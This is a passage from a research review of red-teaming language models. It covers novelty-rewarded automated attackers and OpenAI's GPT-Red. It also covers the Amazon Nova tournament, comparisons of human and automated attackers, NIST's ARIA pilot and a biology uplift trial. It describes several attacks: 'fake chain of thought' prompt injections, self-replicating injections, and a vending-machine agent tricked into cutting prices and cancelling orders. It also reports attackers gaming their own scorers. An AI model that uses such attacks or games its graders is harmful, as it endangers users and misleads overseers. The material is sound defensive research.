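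Rewarding novelty can discourage repetition, but it can also produce new attacks that are useless. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that earlier automated red-teamers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that didn't work. The method in OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) first has a model generate many attack goals, each with its own rule for judging success. It then trains an attacker with one reward for meeting the rule and another for differing from its past attempts.

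*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards based on an attacker's history encourage variety at first but work less well as training continues. Training the defender at the same time, so that old attacks stop working, may only delay the loss of variety. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), attackers facing an updated defender narrowed later, but by the 24th round they had narrowed just as much as those facing a fixed defender.

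### How to measure variety

Rewarding novelty is difficult partly because it requires a measure of how much two attacks differ, and the easy measures are poor. A program can compare the wording of the attacks, or it can convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how similar the lists are. According to He and colleagues, attackers score as novel on both measures by rephrasing a trick or adding irrelevant text.

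Song and colleagues showed that embeddings mostly reflect an attack's topic. With one embedding model, pairs of attacks that shared both a harmful request and a strategy had an average similarity of 0.717, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.649 for pairs that shared only the request and 0.347 for pairs that shared only the strategy. A novelty reward based on these numbers would be much larger for a new request than for a new strategy.

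Their attacker, CoFiBreak, therefore removes the part of the embedding that identifies the request before comparing attacks. It also has a model label the strategies in each attack, and it pays more for those that are rare in the current group. For an attack that uses a single strategy, this reward is

strategy reward = −ln(*p*)

where *p* is the strategy's average share among the group's effective attacks. A strategy with an 80% share earns 0.22 and one with a 5% share earns 3.00. Only attacks that already pass a threshold for effectiveness can earn either reward, so useless novelty pays nothing.

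Song and colleagues trained CoFiBreak against a small Llama model and then tested it on models it hadn't trained against. With ten attempts per goal, it achieved 71.0% of goals on Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 11.0% for the most varied earlier method. On three commercial models, it also found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest earlier attackers. These counts are based on a published list of strategies, so they can't include any kind of attack that isn't on the list.

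PIPETTE, a system developed by He and colleagues, breaks successful attacks down into recurring components instead of using a fixed list. It rewards the attacker for successes that the components already found can't explain. After agents built on three models were trained on the results, adaptive attacks against them succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases on one benchmark, and the agents completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before.

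Another remedy is an archive that keeps the best attack of each kind. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard version, MAP-Elites, which divides attacks among the cells of a grid. The grid might have ten types of harm along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. A new attack competes only with the current holder of its own cell, so a strong role-play attack can't replace a weaker one that uses translation. Rainbow Teaming applied the idea to language models, and the search in *The Attacker Moves Second* sorted its candidates by length and by how much they differed from one another.

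The designer still has to choose the grid. In the November 2026 paper, attacks with similar wording form "species" instead, which is meant to avoid this choice but brings back the problem of measuring similarity by wording. The number of filled cells is also not a count of distinct problems, because one weakness in the target could let the same trick fill a whole row.

Developers can also set a minimum for the variety of attack prompts. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, and also set a minimum for coverage, which they define as the share of threat categories with at least one finding. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, their search found 47 validated vulnerabilities across all six categories, including 12 attack patterns that they considered new. An earlier automated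 method found 23 with the same budget, and fixed templates found 18. Because one finding is enough to cover a category, full coverage doesn't mean that any category was searched thoroughly.

### Attacks that fool the scorer

The loop optimises for the score, so it also exploits any mistakes in the scorer. In one experiment in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the attacker had to make a defended model output a chosen phrase instead of doing its task, and its score depended on how probable that phrase became. It learned to raise the score by writing the phrase over and over, because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern. The higher score was almost no evidence about how well the defence worked. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand before reporting them.

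OpenAI's automated attackers found a subtler error in a program that checked a test model's replies for forbidden characters. The model had been told not to use emojis or other symbols. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) say in *GPT-Red* that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this one.

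These false findings are harder to correct than ordinary judge errors. A judge might wrongly pass 1 in 1,000 failed attacks in a sample that people have labelled. An automated attacker that finds the wording that causes these errors will reuse it, and soon a large share of its successes may be false. The usual correction then fails because it relies on the error rate from the labelled sample, and the attacker has raised the judge's error rate above that. A second judge not used in the search can catch the false findings, unless it makes the same mistakes as the first.

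### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, mainly through prompt injection. The company had already used reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). GPT-Red was a much larger effort. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it with about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

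GPT-Red and a group of defenders trained together. Each round began with an ordinary task, such as answering a question from web search results. GPT-Red received a malicious goal and control of one place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as a single search result. It could try attacks on the defender, read the results and revise the attacks before submitting a final version. Automated checks gave a reward of zero to any attack that broke the rules, for instance by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender then continued the task with the attack in place.

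GPT-Red earned a reward if a valid attack achieved its goal, and a defender earned one if it resisted the attack and completed the user's task. Without the task requirement, a defender could have earned the reward every time by refusing to do anything. OpenAI then updated both sides and repeated the process. As the defenders learned to resist simple attacks, GPT-Red had to find more complicated ones.

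In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that training it against many defenders, each resistant to different attacks, encouraged it to target each one's particular weakness. To test this, they used an attacker trained against nine fixed models, took attacks that had beaten one of the models, and replayed them against the other eight. Many were less effective there, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to specific models.

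The best-known result was a new class of attack that OpenAI calls "fake chain of thought". Many models write out private reasoning before they act. GPT-Red learned to plant text that imitates this reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's instruction as a conclusion it has already reached. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an outside team devised a very similar attack around the same time, and OpenAI later acknowledged the team's work in its paper.

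GPT-Red has also attacked a deployed AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. In September OpenAI disclosed that, in simulations, agents that read certain prompt injections copied them into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) likens these injections to a computer worm.

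OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's announcement, says that fake chain-of-thought attacks reached success rates of 95% or more on GPT-5.1 but succeeded less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hardest test of direct injections, which a user types into the chat, Sol failed a sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. Sol failed on 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct injections.

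That last figure is a share of attempts, so an attacker would need 2,000 attempts on average for each success. GPT-5.6 failed more often on harder tests. According to MIT Technology Review, some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time on GPT-5 and just under 23% of the time on GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues also kept some material out of GPT-5.6's training, including the stronger half of a set of attacks and all tasks in which an agent writes software. When tested on this material, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

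Since GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, its resistance to GPT-Red probably overstates its resistance to other attackers. In the outside benchmark that Schneier reported, single injection attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, about 60 times the 0.05% rate, though the attacks and tasks were different. GPT-5.6 also differs from its predecessors in many ways besides this training, so a controlled experiment on a smaller model is better evidence that the method works. In that experiment, training against an attacker that kept learning produced more resistance than training against fixed attackers.

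GPT-Red has been trained less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so its success against injections is consistent with AISI finding universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing GPT-5.6.

### The Amazon Nova tournament

OpenAI controlled both the attacker and the defender in GPT-Red's training, whereas in 2025 Amazon had separate university teams build the attackers and defenders for a competition. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes three tournaments in which five automated attackers faced five coding assistants built on the same small Amazon model. Each attacker had 200 conversations with each assistant, for a total of 5,000 per tournament, and could send up to five messages in each conversation. Four attackers and four assistants advanced to a final.

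An attacker won a conversation if the assistant wrote Python code with a security flaw or helped with a cyberattack. A program checked the code for flaws, and three security experts judged the remaining conversations by majority vote. To make their work manageable, the experts focused on the attacker's request. They counted an attack as successful if the request was malicious and the assistant replied with any code, even harmless code.

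The organisers wanted to stop teams from repeating one successful attack, so they multiplied each success rate by a variety score:

adjusted rate = success rate × variety / 100

They calculated variety by comparing the wording of every pair of successful conversations. In the third tournament, one attacker succeeded in 19% of its conversations with an assistant, but its variety score of only 60 reduced that rate to 11.4%. Most scores were above 90, so the adjustment usually made little difference. In the published figures, it changed the order of the attackers only once in the three tournaments, when the bottom two swapped places in the second. Sahai and colleagues had no earlier data to guide their choice of measure. They note that it also encourages teams to paraphrase successful attacks, a loophole that He and colleagues later found in the novelty rewards of other attackers.

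The organisers adjusted the assistants' scores more harshly, multiplying each one's defence rate by the fourth power of its usefulness relative to the original model. In the first tournament, one assistant resisted 87.1% of attacks but kept only about 75% of its usefulness, so its score fell to 27.1%.

Attackers won 31% of conversations in the first tournament, 33% in the second and 27% in the third. These similar totals hide a change in what went wrong:

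| Attackers' wins | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a security flaw | 967 | 1,378 | 1,039 |
| Help with a cyberattack | 587 | 237 | 178 |
| Logged as failures | 6 | 22 | 121 |

The assistants became much better at refusing to help with attacks but not at writing secure code. Sahai and colleagues think secure code is the harder problem, because the assistant can't just refuse and has to notice subtle differences between safe and unsafe programs. The attackers were most successful against refusals when they started with harmless requests and introduced the malicious purpose gradually.

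The wins logged as failures appear to be technical faults, and 119 of the 121 in the third tournament involved a single assistant. In one pairing, they made up 59 of the attacker's 72 wins. The flawed code was also repetitive. Two of the 38 types of flaw found in the third tournament, resource leaks and openings for injected system commands, accounted for about 2,400 detections.

Team rankings changed sharply between tournaments. Sahai and colleagues think this happened because the defending teams trained on the attacks that had beaten them, so the most successful attackers revealed the most to defenders. A team could therefore gain by saving its best attack for a later round. The organisers suggest holding tournaments more often, or running one continuously, and ranking teams on their average results so that holding back no longer gives them an advantage.

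## People and automated attackers compared

Four studies have compared people with automated attackers on the same or similar targets. People did better in 2024, automation in early 2025, people again that October, and automation in July 2026. The two sides never had the same time, information and number of tries, so the results depend heavily on each study's rules.

### Conversations against single messages, 2024

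In 2024, researchers usually tested new defences with automated attacks that had to succeed in a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether these defences also withstood multi-turn jailbreaks, which people build up over several messages.

The study tested four defences, each applied to the same small Llama model, using 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Experienced red-teamers attacked through a chat window, with 30 minutes for each request. If one person got only part of the harmful answer, a second started from scratch, and a third tried if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. A request could receive up to 90 minutes of human effort. A jailbreak counted only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o accepted it.

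The automated attackers were six published attacks with their default settings. Two of them used the model's weights, which the human testers couldn't see. Li and colleagues also calculated a combined rate, which counted a request as jailbroken if any of the six attacks worked on it. Against three of the defences, the human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than this combined rate.

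Li and colleagues' main finding is that people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported single-digit success rates under automated attack. On CYGNET, a closed system, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests, whereas automated attacks had never succeeded in its developers' tests. This is the least direct of the comparisons, because Li and colleagues took the automated result from the developers' paper. CYGNET had also resisted automated attacks better than a related defence called RR, yet people jailbroke CYGNET more often. How well a defence resisted automated attacks was therefore a poor predictor of how well it resisted people.

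People's successful jailbreaks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and about 92% of them needed more than one message. This suggests that much of people's advantage came from being able to send several messages. An automated attack called Crescendo could already do this, but the researchers left it out because its code wasn't available. The study therefore shows that the defences were weaker than their developers had reported, but not that people would have beaten programs that could also hold a conversation.

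People also did better against a model whose developers had tried to erase its knowledge of dangerous biology. On 43 questions, their success rate was 25.6 percentage points above the combined rate for the six automated attacks. But the red-teamers weren't biologists and struggled to finish in 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit and stopped after 240 hours in total, an average of more than five and a half hours per question.

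### Persistence and automation on Crucible

Crucible is an online platform where people practise attacking AI systems, for example by getting a chatbot to reveal protected information. Users can type into a chat window or write a program that sends the attacks. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

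These rates count all of one user's attempts on one challenge as a single case. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. The number of attempts also overstates the amount of evidence, because one user made 37,698 of them and the comparison includes only 347 cases involving automation. Users succeeded in 76.9% of the 160 cases where they relied entirely on automation, and in 63.1% of the 187 where they also worked by hand.

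The 5.2% figure for automation seems to be a share of the cases in which a user tried a challenge, although the paper calls it a share of users in one place and of attacks in another. The 1,674 users tried an average of 3.96 challenges each, which makes about 6,630 cases, and 347 is 5.2% of that total.

Automation had the higher success rate on most individual challenges, so a preference for easy challenges probably doesn't explain the gap. Self-selection may explain it, because users chose whether to automate, and someone able and willing to write an attack program is probably more skilled and determined than the average user. The manual group also includes people who typed a few messages and left. Half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer across the platform, and 41.1% never solved a challenge.

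The way Mulla and colleagues identified automation adds to this problem. They inferred it from users' behaviour, starting with rules that labelled a session of more than 1,000 requests as automated and one of ten or fewer as manual. They then trained a classifier, which relied most on the number of requests, and had language models review the likely cases. The comparison is therefore partly between people who made many attempts and people who made few. If every attempt, whether by a person or a program, had a 2% chance of success, a person who made ten would solve a challenge 18% of the time and a program that made 100 would solve it 87% of the time.

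A case also counted as automated if the user ran a program at any point, even if a hand-typed message eventually solved the challenge. On some challenges that needed creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were often about five times as fast. Randomly assigning users to the two methods would give a much better estimate of what automation adds.

Mulla and colleagues all worked for Dreadnode, which built Crucible and gives users example code for automated attacks, so they may not be neutral about automation.

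### The 29 shared scenarios

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, people in a competition and an automated search program attacked 29 of the same scenarios. Each scenario combined a prompt-injection task, a defence and a model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 Mini. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the injected task.

At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, while the program succeeded in 20 (69%) with up to 800 queries per scenario. People also appeared to need fewer queries, but the paper counted each participant's queries separately instead of adding them up. If 300 people made 50 queries each, for example, the group's total would be 15,000.

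Pooling the participants favours people because only one of them has to succeed. If 300 people each have an independent 2% chance of beating a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.8%. In the same competition, only 0.2% of people's submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with the defence that repeats the user's request, but under the pooled rule this counts as a complete success for people.

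The program ran only once on each scenario. Its results varied a lot between runs, so the researchers think several independent runs would have improved its results considerably. If each run had a 69% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of three independent runs would succeed in 97% of them. The gain would be smaller if some scenarios were much harder than others, and zero if the program always failed in the same nine scenarios.

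Comparing the program with individuals removes the advantage a group gets from pooling its results. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two people did worse than the program. Three people are too few to establish a ranking, and they didn't put equal effort into every scenario.

Other rules put the people at a disadvantage. Participants didn't know whether a defence was present, while the program received the filters' confidence scores. To earn points, participants also had to let the agent finish its user's task, and shorter attacks scored higher, whereas the program only had to get the injected task done. A single run of the program therefore did about as well as a committed competitor, but much worse than the whole crowd together.

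### GPT-Red on a copy of the injection arena

OpenAI built a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and had GPT-Red, an automated attacker, attack GPT-5.1 there. In July 2026 the company reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-Red hadn't trained on these scenarios or goals.

The human attacks came from the original competition. OpenAI removed them from the scenarios and had its models write replacements. GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks before submitting one, as it could in training. The competitors could too, but they divided their time among 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues added GPT-5.1 only for the second main wave, and competitors made fewer attempts against it than against the other models.

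The GPT-Red paper describes the 13% for humans as an average success rate, so it is probably not a pooled rate like the 100% from October 2025. The lowest pooled rate for any model in the original arena was 35%, for Claude Opus 4.5, and a pooled rate for GPT-5.1 would be at least that high unless OpenAI's copy used a harder selection of scenarios. The comparison appears to be between a typical human attack and the one that GPT-Red chose after testing its drafts.

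OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5, the model it had trained to make GPT-Red. When GPT-5.5 wrote one attack without trying it on the target, it did about as well as the people on average. It did much better when it could test and revise its attacks. GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of test queries, so both the testing and the specialised training contributed to its result.

Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't always better than people, who may find kinds of attack or whole scenarios that it misses. The arena's participants had already used a form of the "fake chain of thought" technique associated with GPT-Red. Dziemian and colleagues identified it in 13,878 attempts, of which 4.3% succeeded, the highest rate among their 27 strategies.

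OpenAI later replayed the arena's human attacks against GPT-5.6, and none of them worked. GPT-Red, which could adapt its attacks to the new model, succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. People might also have succeeded if they could have adapted their attacks.

### Whether automation has overtaken people

The table gives one result from each study. The rates for people and automated attackers are comparable only to the extent that the two had similar budgets and rules.

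| Study | People's side | Automated side | People | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, CYGNET | Up to three people per request, 30 minutes each | Single-message attacks from the developers' tests | 70.4% of requests | 0% |
| Mulla and colleagues | Users working by hand, no fixed budget | Users who automated some or all of their work | 47.6% of user-challenge cases | 69.5% |
| *The Attacker Moves Second* | Hundreds of people, pooled | One run of up to 800 queries | 100% of scenarios | 69% |
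| OpenAI's GPT-Red announcement | Competition attacks, apparently averaged | Attacks that GPT-Red tested and revised | 13% | 84% of scenarios |

A change in how people's successes are counted is enough to produce the apparent reversal between October 2025 and July 2026. For the five defences with detailed results in *The Attacker Moves Second*, between 0% and 43.7% of people's submissions succeeded, depending on the defence and model. If the researchers had compared the program with the average submission, as OpenAI seems to have done, the program would also have won in 2025, with its 69% success rate. Pooling people's results in the arena would instead raise their success rate from 13% to at least 35%. The true pooled figure could be much higher, so these results don't show whether GPT-Red would beat the whole crowd.

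Automated attackers have nevertheless improved. The 2024 study's automated attackers followed fixed procedures and had to succeed in one message. By 2026, a general-purpose model could match the average competition attack without testing its own attacks, and GPT-Red beat that model under the same conditions. This is good evidence that programs now outperform a typical competitor at injection tasks with a set goal. The evidence that they outperform the best people is much weaker, because none of the four studies gave leading red-teamers and a 2026 attacker the same target, feedback and working time.

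Three of the results also suited the organisations that published them. The 2024 team worked at Scale AI, which carries out red-teaming for clients and used experienced human testers in the study. Dreadnode runs a platform that supports automated attacks, and OpenAI built GPT-Red. Each organisation also chose the rules of its comparison, although its interest in the result doesn't make the measurements wrong.

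All four studies counted goals, challenges or scenarios rather than distinct problems, so a program that used one trick successfully in 84% of scenarios would score far higher than a person who found five unrelated weaknesses in 13% of them. The researchers behind the 2025 search program reviewed its successful attacks and noticed no completely new strategy.

### Personas as a way to guide the program

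People can also use automated tools while they test. PersonaTeaming has a language model rewrite a harmful request as a particular kind of person might ask it. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) first tested the method without human attackers, using up to 150 HarmBench requests and six target models. An earlier automated method, RainbowPlus, succeeded in 15.3% of attempts on average. Adding model-generated personas of expert red-teamers, tailored to each request, raised this to 22.3% and made the wording slightly more varied.

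One handwritten expert persona, a historical revisionist, had an even higher success rate, 25.7%, but its attacks were less varied. Two handwritten personas of ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, succeeded slightly less often than the original method. A stated motive and relevant skills seemed to make attacks more successful, while details of everyday life mostly added variety. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, judged the results and was one of the targets, so a human check of the judgements would make these differences more convincing.

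The researchers then studied 11 people whose jobs involve testing AI systems. Each spent about ten minutes rewriting three harmful requests by hand, ten minutes using a menu of risks and attack styles, and 30 minutes writing personas and working with the attacks the tool generated from them. Participants could edit those attacks or ask for suggestions. This manual editing made up about a third of what they did in the study, so the tool didn't replace their own work.

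All 11 participants said the tool took their personas in directions they wouldn't have thought of. For instance, when one participant described a product designer, the tool produced a request for a speech dismissing the needs of disabled users, and the request succeeded against the target model. Ten participants wrote a persona based on themselves. Participants were more reluctant to pursue harmful content in the first person than when they wrote about someone else, which suggests that a fictional attacker can help testers explore requests they would otherwise avoid.

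Deng and colleagues conclude that the tools made red-teaming more effective, but they base this mainly on observation and interviews. Participants always used the persona tool last, and for three times as long as they had worked by hand, so practice and extra time could explain some of the improvement.

### Dividing an audit between people and AI

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and better-controlled study of 71 students, most of whom had never done red-teaming. The students looked for failures in a shopping chatbot, such as unsafe product advice or invented specifications. They spent 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI help. About half had the help first, which reduces the effect of practice on the comparison.

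The AI suggested attacks, flagged possible failures in the chatbot's answers and drafted reports. The students chose which attacks to send and made the final decision on whether each had succeeded.

With help, the average student's success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% of attempts. Together, the students reported 51 successes in 310 attempts with help and 11 in 248 without it. Thirty students had a higher success rate with help, six had a lower one, and 35 had no successes with or without help.

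With the AI's help, individual students also searched more widely, using an average of 3.3 attack strategies instead of 2.5 and asking about more kinds of product. The range of failures they targeted barely changed. As a group, the students had already covered every strategy and type of failure in the study's lists without help, so the AI spread known approaches to more students. This would help someone testing alone, but a team of 71 might gain less. Using more strategies also doesn't necessarily mean that the students found more distinct problems.

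The AI's suggestions sometimes narrowed students' thinking. Twenty-four students said the AI gave them ideas they might not have had, but six said its examples influenced or limited what they tried next. One started writing prompts in the AI's style after using a few of its suggestions. Some of the four industry practitioners interviewed afterwards had a similar concern, and one said generated prompts can "converge upon averages".

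Successes may have risen partly because the students judged the answers differently. Attacks that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time when they had AI help and 4.4% when they didn't. They may have learned from the AI's suggestions, but the AI also flagged possible failures in the answers. It flagged 275 of the 310 attempts, and the student recorded the same type of failure in 264 of those.

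Students counted only 51 attacks as successful, so they didn't accept every flag. However, they rated 133 of the assisted attempts as high or critical in severity. These ratings seem inconsistent with the success verdicts, because it is hard to see how an unsuccessful attack could expose a critical failure. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which involved AI help. This would distinguish better attacks from more generous verdicts.

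With AI help, the students put much less of their own work into the reports, submitting 150 of the 160 AI drafts unchanged. The median report was 52 words long with help and 16 without, but one student admitted that with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". A developer who receives such a report can't assume that a person has independently checked its conclusions. The practitioners wanted a full record of each attack so they could repeat it after a fix, and also wanted to test the auditing AI itself. If its failure detector changes between two audits, the number of reported failures can fall even though the chatbot is no safer.

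## Tests with ordinary users

Red-teamers try to make an AI system fail, but most users want it to work. An expert who jailbreaks a recipe chatbot in six hours shows that someone could misuse it, but not how often it suggests peanuts to people who have told it they are allergic to them. To find that out, testers have to watch people use the chatbot for its normal purpose.

When red-teamers attack a model, judges usually decide whether its response contains forbidden instructions, not whether an untrained person could carry them out. Researchers have studied the second question separately by giving novices an AI model and a difficult task.

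### NIST's ARIA pilot

The US standards agency NIST has tested the same chatbots with fixed prompts, red-teamers and ordinary users. Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). According to the *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), the fixed prompts would check that an application worked as its developer claimed, and the red-teamers would see how many violations they could provoke. The tests with ordinary users, which NIST calls field testing, would show how often people met harmful or helpful information in regular use.

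NIST used three scenarios, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk:

| Scenario | Risk it represents | Red-teamers' goal | Field testers' task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Easier access to dangerous information | Get the chatbot to reveal a plot | Learn about a series without spoilers |
| Meal Planner | Worse results for some groups of people | Get recipes that break a user's dietary rules | Plan a meal that suits their own diet |
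| Pathfinder | False statements made with confidence | Get false travel information | Plan a trip |

Each scenario had guardrails, which specified what the chatbot should and shouldn't provide. NIST (2025) told red-teamers to "break" them, either by extracting prohibited content or by making the chatbot withhold something harmless. Field testers first chatted about any topic they liked. They then worked through the scenarios, sending as many messages as they felt they needed to get the information, and filled in a questionnaire after each scenario. The scripts of fixed prompts had three questions about television, eight about meals and five about travel.

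The stand-ins let NIST run the tests without handling real secrets, but they may not predict how a chatbot handles the real risk. Developers work hard to make models withhold weapons information and probably much less hard to protect the ending of a television series, so a chatbot that leaks spoilers might still be good at withholding dangerous information.

### How the ARIA scores work

Seven annotators assessed 508 dialogues, each between one tester and one application. NIST planned not to tell the annotators which method had produced a dialogue, although a red-teamer's messages would often have revealed it.

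Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how NIST combined the annotators' assessments with the testers' own answers. They converted every judgement and questionnaire answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, and calculated a score for each method:

method score = (annotators' score + testers' score) / 2

For the television application, annotators gave red-teaming a score of 3.75 and the red-teamers gave it 3.34, for an average of 3.55. The fixed prompts had no human tester, so their score comes from the annotators alone. An application's overall score is the highest of its three method scores.

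NIST published example scores for three of the applications:

| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each application did a different task, so the scores can't be compared between applications, and application C's 6.30 doesn't show that it is less safe than application A. Greenberg and colleagues also decided against ranking the models because the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty.

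The method with the highest risk score was different in each row. If NIST had only used red-teaming, it would have recorded lower scores for applications B and C. But for application B, the extra risk in field testing was mostly dissatisfaction. The field testers rated the chatbot unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, with a score of 5.00 on each. The score for revealing spoilers was 0.0, which means that at least half of the testers strongly disagreed that the chatbot had revealed any.

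Application B's ranking also depends on whether the field testers' questionnaire scores are summarized by their median or their mean. NIST used the median of the field testers' five questionnaire scores, 5.00, but the mean of the red-teamers' scores. Using the field testers' mean, 3.33, would lower the field-testing score from 4.29 to 3.46, just below red-teaming's 3.55.

Application C's high score came from the eight scripted questions, which were all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. Annotators scored its basic functionality at 9.00 on these prompts but 1.88 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the application may have handled isolated automated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not have resembled real meal planning. Several of the questions begin as if continuing a conversation, which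 could confuse an application that received each one alone. The researchers also warn that the high scores came from small samples. Taking the highest of three scores is cautious, but one unreliable result can then determine the total.

The annotators' scores for guardrail violations alone are closer to what a red-teamer would count. On those scores, measured risk was highest in red-teaming for application A (3.87) and application B (5.40), and with the fixed prompts for application C (5.33). Field testing never produced the highest score. In these examples, it mainly showed that a chatbot could withhold the information it was meant to protect and still disappoint its users.

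The scoring drew on only 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers, with annotations from 196 sessions. A group of 19 can find common problems but will usually miss rare ones. A fault that affects one user in 1,000 would affect 1,000 people in a product with a million users, but the chance that any of the 19 testers would encounter it is only about 2%. NIST planned to use many more testers in the first full evaluation.

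### Guardrail judgements before and after calibration

Before calibration, when asked whether a guardrail had been violated, annotators answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. In another 223 cases, an earlier answer made the question unnecessary. The calibrated results contain 49 "yes" answers and 218 "no" answers. The share of yes-or-no answers that were "yes" therefore fell from 29% to 18%.

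In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) planned to handle disagreement between annotators through calibration. Annotators would meet regularly to discuss difficult cases, then try to reach consensus in a formal review. If they couldn't agree, NIST would keep their separate answers instead of taking a majority vote. Amironesei, in *The Role of Annotation in ARIA*, adds that annotators' feedback at this stage would improve the process.

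If the pilot followed this plan, each of the 267 calibrated answers is more trustworthy than an original answer. But 267 answers can't cover all 508 dialogues, so the fall from 29% to 18% doesn't necessarily mean that annotators changed their minds. For example, if three annotators all reported a violation in the same dialogue, they would contribute three "yes" answers before a review and perhaps one after it. The reviewed dialogues might also have differed from the rest.

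Both percentages combine field tests with red-teaming and fixed prompts, so neither is an estimate of how often an ordinary user would encounter a violation. That estimate would need the calibrated answers for field testing alone.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Uplift is the extra ability that AI gives someone beyond what they could manage with other tools. Researchers can measure it by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI. Biology has attracted the most concern, because models do so well on written tests. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

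*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that modelled parts of the process of producing a virus. Of these, 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The people who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

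Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. These results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The uncertainty is this large because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the internet-only group's actual success rate, the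 trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit from these models, but weak evidence against a modest one.

Other results point towards a modest benefit. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

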